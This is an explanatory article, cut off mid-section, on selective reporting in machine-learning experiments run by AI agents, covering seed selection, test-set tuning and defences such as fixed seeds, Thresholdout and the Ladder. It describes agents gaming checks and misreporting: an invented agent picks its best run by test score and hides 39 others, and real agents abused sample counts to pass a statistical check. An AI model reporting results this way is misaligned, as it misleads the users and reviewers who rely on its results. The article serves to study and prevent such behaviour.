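# Selective reporting across many runs in machine-learning experiments run by AI agents

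## How an agent turns many training runs into one reported result

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they came out, without saying so. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts how psychology and economics have spent much of the past two decades dealing with the damage it does. Machine learning now has its own version of the problem because AI agents have begun to run experiments. These agents are language models that plan, write and run code in a loop, then write up the results. An agent can train dozens of models and write a paper about the one that scored best. The reported score is real, and anyone who reruns the released code will get it, but it makes the method look better than it is because the reader doesn't know how many other models were trained.

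*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of AI research agents into four stages: generating a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. A user typically starts the whole process with a single prompt. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to maximise accuracy on the 500 test questions of a mathematics benchmark, which makes the test score the agent's target from the start.

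### One project, from prompt to paper

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a better way to train a small model that sorts customer emails by topic. The user supplies 20,000 labelled emails and a baseline, an existing training method whose model sorts 82.0% of emails correctly.

The emails are split into three sets. The model learns from the training set by adjusting its weights until its answers fit the labels. The validation set is held out from training and used to compare versions of the method. The test set is also held out, and is used to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new emails. Luo and colleagues write that for this estimate to be fair, the test set should be "invoked only once", at the end.

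The agent proposes to give extra weight to emails that the model gets wrong early in training. The method's hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each update step and how much extra weight those emails get. A configuration is a method plus its hyperparameters, data and code settings. The random seed is a number that fixes what the configuration leaves to chance, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training emails. A run is one training and evaluation of one configuration with one seed.

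The agent starts with four configurations and five seeds for each, which makes 20 runs. They average 81.6% on the test set, a little worse than the baseline's 82.0%. After reading the scores, the agent changes the method so that the extra weight applies only after the first pass through the data. It tries four configurations of the new version with the same five seeds. These 20 runs average 82.1%, and the best of them reaches 83.4%. That run ranked eleventh of the 40 on the validation set, but the agent's script prints both scores after every run, and the agent selects the run by its test score. It then writes a paper with a two-row table that lists 82.0% for the baseline and 83.4% for the new method.

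Nothing in the table is false, but a reader who retrains the model should expect a score near 82%. The gap between that score and the reported one tends to widen with the run count, the number of runs the agent picked from (here $k = 40$). The agent made three separate choices to produce the reported score. It reported the highest-scoring seed, used test-set scores to choose between configurations, and left out the first four configurations because they had failed. All 40 scores are still in the execution log, the record of commands, outputs and intermediate results that builds up while the agent works.

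Forty runs is a realistic number for one attempt. In one task from *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents made eight attempts to speed up the training of a small language model and logged 310 experiments, or about 39 per attempt.

### P-values, p-hacking and forking paths

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from fields that report p-values. The American Statistical Association (ASA, 2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than the one observed. In the email project, the model might be "the new method is no better than the baseline". Two equally good methods will differ a little by luck over a handful of seeds, and the p-value is the chance that luck alone produces a gap at least as large as the one the agent saw. People often misread it as the chance that the method is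 useless. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

That convention carries a guarantee. If there is no real effect, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

A researcher who tests a useless method once, using an analysis fixed before looking at the data, has at most a 5% chance of a significant result. With 20 independent analyses of pure noise, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. This is why one of the ASA's six principles is that "proper inference requires full reporting and transparency" (Retraction Watch, *We're using a common statistical test all wrong*, 2016).

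P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), who named the practice, recall that they and many researchers they knew readily admitted to dropping variables, conditions or participants to reach significance. *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) reports two experiments they ran on whether listening to a song, such as "When I'm 64", changes a person's age. With enough undisclosed flexibility, they found significant evidence that it does.

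In *P-Curve*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons distinguish p-hacking, where scientists report only the analyses that worked, from publication bias, where they report only the studies that worked. Selective reporting of training runs can take either form. A run with a new seed is a new experiment, so leaving it out resembles publication bias. Scoring existing outputs with a new metric is a new analysis, so reporting only the metrics that worked resembles p-hacking. Many machine-learning tables contain no p-values, but picking the highest of 40 accuracies is selective in the same way as picking the lowest p-value.

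Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, came to regret the term "p-hacking" because it suggests someone trying one analysis after another, so researchers who know they ran only one conclude that the problem cannot be theirs. In their account, the problem can arise without any conscious search. Let $y$ be the data, $T$ the test and $\phi$ all the choices that go into the test, such as which cases to exclude or which groups to compare. In a preregistered test, $T(y;\phi)$, the researcher sets $\phi$ in advance. In what Gelman and Loken call fishing, the researcher computes many versions and reports the best. Forking paths are the case in between, $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

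One example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. The pattern might appear only among men or only among women, and there is a theory to explain either result (for men, that they are more ideological). A researcher who notices the pattern among men and tests it there has run only one test, and a sensible one, but the p-value is still wrong because different data could have led to a different test. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, calls this "multiple potential testing".

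Gelman and Loken defend criticizing researchers for analyses they never did, though they accept that it looks odd. They argue that a p-value is itself a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who uses one has to let others ask what would have happened with different data. They also say the problem shrinks when effects are large and measurements are precise. A gain of one percentage point over a baseline doesn't meet those conditions if results vary by about as much between seeds.

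Agents can let the data shape their choice of analysis as easily as people can, a problem known as forking paths. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, treat the agent as a function that takes a prompt, a dataset and some randomness and returns one analysis. If an agent studying the minimum wage looks at the data and chooses to focus on teenagers because the effect seems larger there than among adults, the p-value for teenagers loses its usual guarantee on the false-positive rate, even if the agent codes the test correctly and describes it accurately. This can happen even when the agent isn't searching for a favorable result. In the email project, it might train a single model, notice that most of the errors are in very short emails, and decide to report accuracy on emails of more than 50 words.

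### Three conditions

A reported result is selective when three conditions hold together:

1. Several runs existed.
2. The choice of which to report depended on their results.
3. Nobody told the reader.

The 83.4% figure meets all three conditions. Intent is not one of them, because the figure misleads the reader equally whether or not the agent meant it to, and an agent's intent is hard to establish.

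Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each does. An agent that trains once and reports the score may have been lucky, but it hasn't selected among results. If the agent had decided before it started to report the sixth configuration with the first seed, selection would not have biased the score, even if the agent never mentioned the other 39 runs. If the table caption had read "best of 40 runs by test accuracy", a reader could have discounted the figure. Disclosure can also be partial. "Best of several seeds" tells a reader that the agent chose among runs but omits the run count, and a reader needs both the count and the selection rule to correct the number.

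The second condition needs care when the agent uses a validation set. If the agent had picked the best run by validation accuracy and only then looked at the test score, its choice would still have depended on results, but not on the ones in the table. The test score would then be an unbiased estimate of that trained model's performance. This is standard practice for choosing a configuration, but it works less well for choosing a seed, because someone who trains the method again gets a new random draw rather than the model selected for its high score.

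The agent that reported only the longer emails had one run, so the definition does not cover it. Its number is misleading for a related reason, but counting runs will not reveal the problem.

### Fabrication, leakage and open search

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. Of the numbers without proper support, roughly four in five existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, an error they call misattribution. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Commentary on bad papers by AI agents tends to focus instead on fabrication, meaning numbers that no experiment produced. The researchers do not assume that even the remaining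 fifth were fabricated, because an agent may compute a value and never save it.

The 83.4% comes from the run that the paper describes, and its metric and label are correct. Someone who traced every number in the paper to its source would find nothing wrong.

Leakage is a different fault, in which the model has trained on test data. To check for it, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a model that had learned the true rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that ceiling suggests that the model saw the flipped labels in training. Picking the best of 40 runs without leakage could exceed the ceiling only by a small margin, through chance. The two faults overlap, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because in a broader sense test information leaks whenever it feeds back into any stage of building or tuning. The agent in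 the email project leaked test information in this broader sense when it rewrote its method after reading test scores, though it never trained on a test email.

Vaccaro writes that testing fifteen wordings of a prompt before settling on one is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but that the reader needs to know about it. Gelman would go further and show all the relevant comparisons, ideally combined in one statistical model, rather than a single preregistered test. Some work by agents already comes close to full reporting. *Athanor* (2026), on a system of agents that fine-tune language models, includes a plot of single evaluations with a warning that they tend to be high, and gives means over several seeds elsewhere. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the full record of two agent-run projects and found no hidden or misrepresented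 experiments.

### What agents change

People selected their results long before agents did, but selecting used to take effort. Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how much time and money another attempt takes and by how many defensible choices the researcher has. Studies with human participants leave many choices open, but each attempt takes weeks and costs money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. Behavioural experiments on AI agents, which Vaccaro studies, leave many choices open, and each attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. She ran 2,430 versions of one such experiment, which tested whether an earlier number pulls a language model's later estimate towards it, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across versions.

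Training a model costs more than pennies, so her figures do not carry over directly. But an agent has the same flexibility once it writes its own training and evaluation code, and it also saves human time, since nobody has to sit through every run.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show how little effort it now takes to get a wanted answer. They gave two agents the same American health survey, asked one for evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other for evidence of no link, and held both to defensible methods. The first agent found depression scores 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant link (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060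 and so includes the first agent's estimate. The agents disagreed about whether the link is significant, which is what tends to end up in an abstract. The demonstration is a toy example and covers only what agents do when somebody asks for a particular answer.

The last change helps the reader, because software can save every command an agent issues and every output. A human researcher's abandoned attempts mostly vanish, and Vaccaro notes that many of these choices leave no visible trace in the published paper. *Open-Endedness Bench* scores 119 attempts by agents using only logs already saved from other benchmarks. Prime Intellect has published the traces, the scratchpads and a run-by-run ledger from its own agents' training experiments. Gunsilius and colleagues also point out that, because an agent is a program, a researcher can reset it and run it again on altered data to see whether it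 would have made the same choice. All of this depends on somebody keeping the log and sharing it with the paper. The user in the email project received only a PDF and a script that prints 83.4%.

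## Choosing the best random seed

Picking the best seed is the easiest of the agent's three choices in the email project to analyse, because only the seed changes between runs. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that, on a simulated hovering task, the learning curves from five training runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

### How much the best seed adds

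Suppose one configuration's scores across seeds follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A single run should score near $\mu$, typically differing from it by roughly $s$. Now suppose an agent does $k$ independent runs and reports the best score.

The best score lies below a given value only if all $k$ scores do. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one run lands less than $x$ standard deviations above the mean, the probability that the best of $k$ does so is $\Phi(x)^k$. The derivative of that expression gives the distribution of the best score, and its average is

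$$E[\text{best of } k] = \mu + m_k s, \qquad m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, k\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{k-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Seeds tried ($k$) | Expected inflation ($m_k s$) | Inflation if $s$ = 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16$s$ | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54$s$ | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.87$s$ | 1.12 |
| 50 | 2.25$s$ | 1.35 |
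| 100 | 2.51$s$ | 1.50 |

Say the email agent had settled on one configuration that was exactly as good as the baseline, with a mean of 82.0% and an $s$ of 0.6 points. The best of 20 seeds would score 83.1% on average. If the agent compared that score with the baseline's mean, the method would appear to gain 1.1 points despite being no better. The probability that at least one of the 20 runs beats the baseline's mean by at least half a point is about 99%.

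Inflation grows fastest over the first few seeds. Five seeds give almost half the inflation of 100, and going from 50 to 100 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation. Reporting the best seed for the baseline as well removes the bias from the comparison if both methods have the same $s$ and the same number of seeds. If the new method varies more between seeds, with an $s$ of 0.9 against the baseline's 0.6, reporting the best of 20 seeds for both still favours the new method by almost 0.6 points.

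*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the inflation in AUC on 1,965 datasets. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For random forests, which combine many partly random decision trees, the best of 5 seeds beat the mean by an average of 0.012. This gap rose to 0.016 for 10 seeds, 0.021 for 25, 0.024 for 50 and 0.026 for 100. The paper fits a logarithmic curve to these averages and describes it as empirical, but the bell-curve formula with $s$ = 0.0105 also matches all five to three decimal places. Logistic regression, whose training reaches the same solution whatever the seed, showed no inflation. The amount depends on the setup, and in another experiment in the same paper the inflation from 10 seeds was 0.045.

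### How researchers found the problem

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran two systems that find names of people and places in text. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 91.21% for their system and claimed a significant improvement over Lample and colleagues' 90.94%. Across 86 seeds, the Ma and Hovy system scored between 89.99% and 91.00%, with a median of 90.64%. The Lample system had a higher median, 90.81%, across 41 seeds. Reimers and Gurevych concluded that the ranking should be reversed.

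Their data also show that the bell curve can fail when scores are bunched towards the top. The worst of the 86 seeds scored 0.65 points below the median and the best only 0.36 above it, so the formula predicts a best score about 0.2 points too high.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Henderson and colleagues also wrote that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to select the top few of several trials. According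 to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. The mean accuracy was 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the scores ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard writes that the computer vision community would widely consider a gap of that size significant. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the mean was 75.48%, the standard deviation was 0.10 and the best score was 75.69%. The formula predicts 90.9% for the best of the 10,000 seeds and 75.7% for the best of the 50.

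Picard also described how researchers can select a seed without intending to. Changing a setting that makes no real difference still produces a new random draw, so keeping the changes that score higher amounts to searching for a lucky seed, even if the seed in the code stays the same. An agent can do this in an afternoon by making 40 small edits and keeping the best one.

For *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each source of randomness. They found that the total variation was about as large as the typical published gain. In their simulations, comparing two methods on a single run each produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter.

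### Seed noise in recent models

The measurements most relevant to research agents come from *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex tried to improve a four-billion-parameter language model. Across three training seeds, most of the standard deviations were between one and three points. The largest was 6.9 points, for the model Codex trained, on programming problems. That model averaged 63.9%, slightly below the starting model's 65.0%. By the formula, the best of three such seeds would average 69.7%. An agent that reported only its best seed would typically show a gain of more than four points from training that had, on average, made the model slightly worse. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

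Other recent work finds noise of similar importance. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) using eight seeds, and benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds. Much of the variation remained when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights changed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from a 1,000-question test. *SERA* (2026) notes that published gains in coding-agent research are typically 1–3%, and that many lie within one standard deviation of the noise between runs. In one of its experiments, two seeds favoured one setting and a third favoured another.

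Some comparisons vary much less from seed to seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models with and without an extra first stage of training, using three seeds. The models without it averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across many tasks. Compared with the same seed, the models with the extra stage scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher. Comparing two methods on the same seed can cancel luck that affects both, and averaging over many tasks also helps steady the result. On a single grammar benchmark, the same comparison ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

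Sharing a seed doesn't always reduce the noise in a comparison. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) compared versions of a conversational agent on the same tasks with the same seeds, and within a task the paired outcomes were almost uncorrelated. The simulated user's first message differed in 59% of the pairs. An agent running experiments therefore has to measure $s$ for each metric and setup before it can say whether a gain exceeds the noise.

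### One trained model or a method

Whether choosing a seed misleads anyone depends on the claim. *Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for the model that one set of hyperparameters and one seed produce. "This model sorts 83% of emails correctly" is a claim about a seeded model, which is what matters to a company about to deploy it. "Giving extra weight to difficult emails improves training" is a claim about a method, and so about the results other people will get when they train with their own seeds.

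Suppose the user wants a model to deploy, so the agent trains 20 models with different random seeds and ships the one with the best validation score. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, counts this as a safe use. He treats the seed as a hyperparameter and argues that leaving it untuned underestimates how well an architecture can perform.

How much the model improves depends on how well validation scores predict test scores across seeds. If their correlation is $\rho$ and both follow bell curves, the expected gain in the test score is $\rho\, m_k s$. Reimers and Gurevych found a rank correlation of only 0.23 for the Lample system. With that correlation, 20 seeds and an $s$ of 0.6, the gain is about 0.26 points, compared with 1.1 points of pure inflation when the agent picks by test score. The 0.26 points are real, but the user gets them only by using the chosen model or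 repeating the whole selection. To present them as a gain from the method, the agent would have to define the method as "train 20 times and keep the best on validation", report the compute used, and apply the same selection to the baseline.

The mean over seeds is a better basis for a claim about a method than the best seed's score, but it can still be too narrow. Bethard objects to comparing architectures by varying only the seed, because that samples a "small biased slice" of the models each can produce. Of the 85 language-processing papers he reviewed, 24 did this and another 24 used a single fixed seed. Experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues give his objection some support. Averaging over as many as 100 sets of initial weights was at best as precise as two full repeats with new data splits and a new hyperparameter search. A mean over 20 seeds describes one configuration on one dataset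 well, but it doesn't show that the method would outperform others with different settings.

If an agent reports that its score is the best of 20 seeds, a reader who also knows $s$ can subtract the expected inflation. But as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, reporting only the best run "identifies the luckiest draw". The agent has already completed all 20 runs, so it could add their mean and standard deviation without running any more.

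Rerunning only after a bad seed is harder to spot, because each rerun looks like a sensible check. Suppose the agent's method is exactly as good as the baseline. The agent trains once and keeps the score if it beats the baseline's mean. Otherwise it trains again and reports the second score. Half of the reported scores then come from the upper half of the bell curve, which averages $0.80s$ above the mean, and the rest come from ordinary runs, so the average inflation is $0.40s$. If the agent instead keeps retraining until it beats the baseline's mean, the inflation rises to $0.80s$, and this takes only two runs on average. With an $s$ of 0.6 points, allowing one rerun adds 0.24 points on average, and allowing unlimited reruns adds 0.48.

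Rerunning an experiment because its score was bad can also make a useless fix look effective. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, tasks chosen because the agent had failed them went from a 46.4% success rate to 50.8% when rerun without changes, and tasks it had always solved fell from 100% to 92.9%. An agent that edits its code after a bad run and then gets a better score may be seeing the same effect. Replacing a run that crashed because of a hardware fault is different, since the decision doesn't depend on a score.

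*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems and a framework for checking whether its good results are due to seed noise. The framework first measures the noise by running a fixed baseline on several seeds. It then retests the agent's best result on new seeds and accepts the improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin.

### Eight seeds the agent cannot change

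Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested a stricter rule on a large scale in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. Agents built on 18 language models tried to train a small GPT with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.

To claim a record, an agent runs a script that trains its recipe eight times, using seeds the agent cannot change. A verification program, which the agent also cannot change, accepts the claim only if the mean loss of the eight runs is below 3.27859. Using the mean removes the reward for one lucky seed, and fixing the seeds stops the agent from replacing a bad seed with a better one.

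Fixing the number of seeds at eight also matters, because an agent that can add seeds one at a time and stop as soon as the average passes gets another chance with each new seed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), on an experiment from May, describes a noise requirement meant to "prevent seed hacking", but the number of runs behind a claim varied. One table lists a record based on 31 runs and another based on 8. The company says it tightened the rules because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

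The margin between 3.28 and 3.27859 allows for the luck that remains in an average of eight runs. That average has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{8}$. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand, and for a bell curve this means a margin of 3.09 standard deviations of the average:

$$3.09 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.00141, \qquad \text{so } s \approx 0.0013.$$

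An independent measurement suggests that this is about right. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), which covers a related contest to minimise training time, reports a loss of 3.27941 ± 0.00145 over ten runs. If the standard deviation in Prime Intellect's task were also 0.00145, a recipe with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck in about one in 340 claims.

The margin also rejects some recipes that work. A recipe with a true mean of 3.279 meets the target, but with an $s$ of 0.0013 it would pass less than one time in five. The tuned baseline, which the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps, needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's rule.

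Repeated claims bring back some of the risk of a lucky pass. The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a single claim about a recipe whose true mean is exactly 3.28. Over 100 independent claims about such recipes, the chance of at least one lucky pass is about 10%, or about 26% if $s$ is 0.00145. Recipes further from the target are much less likely to pass by luck, so these figures are close to a worst case.

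An agent gains little by resubmitting the same recipe on the same seed. The loss shifts slightly because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable, but Prime Intellect reports that this noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds. Small edits to the recipe give the agent a better chance of a lucky result, for the reason Picard gave. The results are not completely independent, though. Agents in the experiment could compare two recipes more precisely by running both on the same seed, which suggests that some of a seed's effect on the loss carries over from one recipe to the next.

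That carry-over also means that an agent that keeps tuning on the same eight seeds may end up with a recipe that suits those seeds. Screening can add to this. If an agent tries 20 equally good recipes on one of the eight seeds and submits the best, luck improves the winner's result on that seed by $1.87s$ on average. This lowers the eight-run average by about 0.0003, or a fifth of the margin. Testing the final record once on new seeds, after the agent has stopped, would remove this advantage. A stricter threshold for agents that make many claims would account for the repeated attempts.

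Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 attempts the agent measured the noise itself. Those attempts tended to rank near the top of the results, but this may be because stronger models are better both at measuring noise and at finding improvements. Weaker models often abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad run, which is the opposite mistake to picking a lucky seed.

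Prime Intellect also selected among attempts when it compared the models, and disclosed this. It usually gave each model at least three attempts and continued the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two attempts by the same model with the same software were typically about 54 steps apart. If the results follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps, and the best of three attempts would beat the average one by about 40 steps. After 24 hours, the best attempt by Claude Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps and the best by Opus 5 was at 3,045, a gap that could easily be luck. The selection doesn't clearly favour either model, but a single attempt by either would on average produce a slower recipe than the table shows.

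## Tuning on the test set

The email agent never trained on a test email, but it changed its method after reading test scores and used them to pick its final run. That is enough to bias the result, because every finite test set has quirks. Suppose the test emails include more invoices than customers usually send. A change that helps only with invoices then raises the test score by more than it raises accuracy on new emails. The agent keeps the change and builds the next version on it, so its configurations gradually become fitted to these particular emails. Each choice that depends on the test scores makes them a worse guide to performance on new data.

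Retraining with new seeds removes the luck of a good seed but not the bias from tuning on the test set. A configuration that suits the quirks of a test set tends to keep its advantage on that set with every seed.

### How much the best of 50 gains

A model that sorts 80% of all emails correctly will rarely score exactly 80% on a sample of 1,000. The typical size of the chance difference, called the standard error, is

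$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 points. Now suppose an agent tests 50 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 80%. By the formula for the expected best of $k$ runs, the highest of 50 independent scores lies 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks about 2.8 points better than it is.

In practice the scores are not independent, because every model answers the same 1,000 emails. Most models fail on the ambiguous ones, and a test set with few of those raises all 50 scores together. If any two scores have correlation $\rho$, each score is the sum of a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a separate part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared part has no effect on which configuration wins. The expected inflation therefore depends only on the separate part:

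$$\text{inflation} = m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.7, the figure falls from 2.8 points to about 1.6. At 80% accuracy, that correlation means two models are both right or both wrong on about 90% of the emails. Scoring the baseline on the same test set cancels only the error the models share, so the claimed gain still includes the 1.6 points.

The size of the test set matters more than the correlation. These are the expected inflations for the best of 50 equally good configurations at 80% accuracy:

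| Test examples | Standard error | Inflation, independent scores | Inflation, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first row is the size of the mathematics benchmark in Luo and colleagues' example.

### Fixed lists and adaptive search

The table assumes that the agent wrote down its 50 configurations before it saw any score. In that case there is a guarantee that holds whatever the models are. If $k$ models are fixed in advance, the chance that any of their scores on $n$ examples is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

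$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 50 models and 1,000 test examples, all 50 scores are within 6.2 points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 5,000 models, the margin is only 7.8 points, because it depends on the number of models only through the logarithm.

An agent that reads each score before it chooses the next configuration loses this guarantee. Its fiftieth model depends on the previous 49 scores, and with a different sample of emails it would have trained a different model. The guarantee now has to cover every model the agent could have reached. Gelman and Loken make the same point about analyses nobody ran. A score on 1,000 examples can take 1,001 values, so there are up to $1001^{49}$ possible fiftieth models, by the counting argument in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). With that number in place of $k$, the margin grows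 to about 41 points, which is too wide to be useful.

That is a worst case, but a simple procedure can produce the same kind of bias. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that requires no knowledge of the task. The participant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 hidden answers and 500 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 55% and the majority vote about 65%, although the vote's true accuracy is still 50%. For $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, the bias grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for the vote and only with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for the best single submission. Honest researchers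 would not submit random answers, but they routinely combine models that scored well on the test set, and Mania and colleagues note the resemblance.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that holdout scores can be inflated without anyone trying to inflate them. Its experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept only the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, which looks like a sensible check. The analyst then built a simple classifier from the 500 of these that correlated most strongly on the training set. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, about 13 points above its true accuracy, while the standard error was only half a point.

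### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to keep using a holdout set without this happening. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout data. Whoever runs it sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget for how many times the analyst may overfit. It then handles each model as follows:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
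2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and takes one from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that changing any one holdout example would barely affect the probability of any answer. This keeps the analyst from learning about individual examples and so from fitting a model to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set, though its answers could be off by up to the four-point threshold.

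The number of models that Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, notes that the method's budget, the number of overfit models it can handle, grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The budget is the harder limit for an agent, because neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Each model with, for example, 99% training accuracy and 82% holdout accuracy uses up one unit of the budget. Dwork and colleagues allow the holdout score to be compared with an estimate from somewhere other than the training set, so an agent could supply its validation score, which should be much closer to the holdout score.

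The formal guarantee also needs far more data than most projects have. For 50 models, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about five million holdout examples, compared with about 1,500 for a list of 50 models fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran their experiment with looser ones. The theorem doesn't prove that the method works on a small test set, though it may well work there.

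### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method is simpler, because it gives up on scoring every model and tracks only the best one so far. It needs a step size, say one point:

1. The host scores a new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than one point, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest point, and it becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the host publishes the previous best again.

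If the email agent's best score is 82% and its next model gets 82.6%, the published score stays at 82%. The agent would see the same score if the model had gotten 75%, so it can't build on a lucky gain of 0.6 points. If a model gets 83.4%, the published score rises to 83%.

The Ladder works because it can publish only a limited number of improvements before it reaches 100%. Everything the participant has learned about the hidden labels therefore fits in a short list of which submissions improved and to what score. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of exact scores, so the guarantee has to cover fewer possible models. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of $\log(k)/n$, while publishing exact scores allows an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

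A fixed step is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new model with the previous best on each example and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They tried the voting attack on a leaderboard with nearly exact scores and on the Ladder, using 4,000 hidden labels. The leaderboard with nearly exact scores soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would give.

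They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own system. The participants had overfitted very little, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting, but not how much it would help when there is more.

### Why famous benchmarks lasted

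By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few benchmarks for almost a decade, and theory suggested that much of the progress might not be real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took images from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored a wide range of published models on the new sets.

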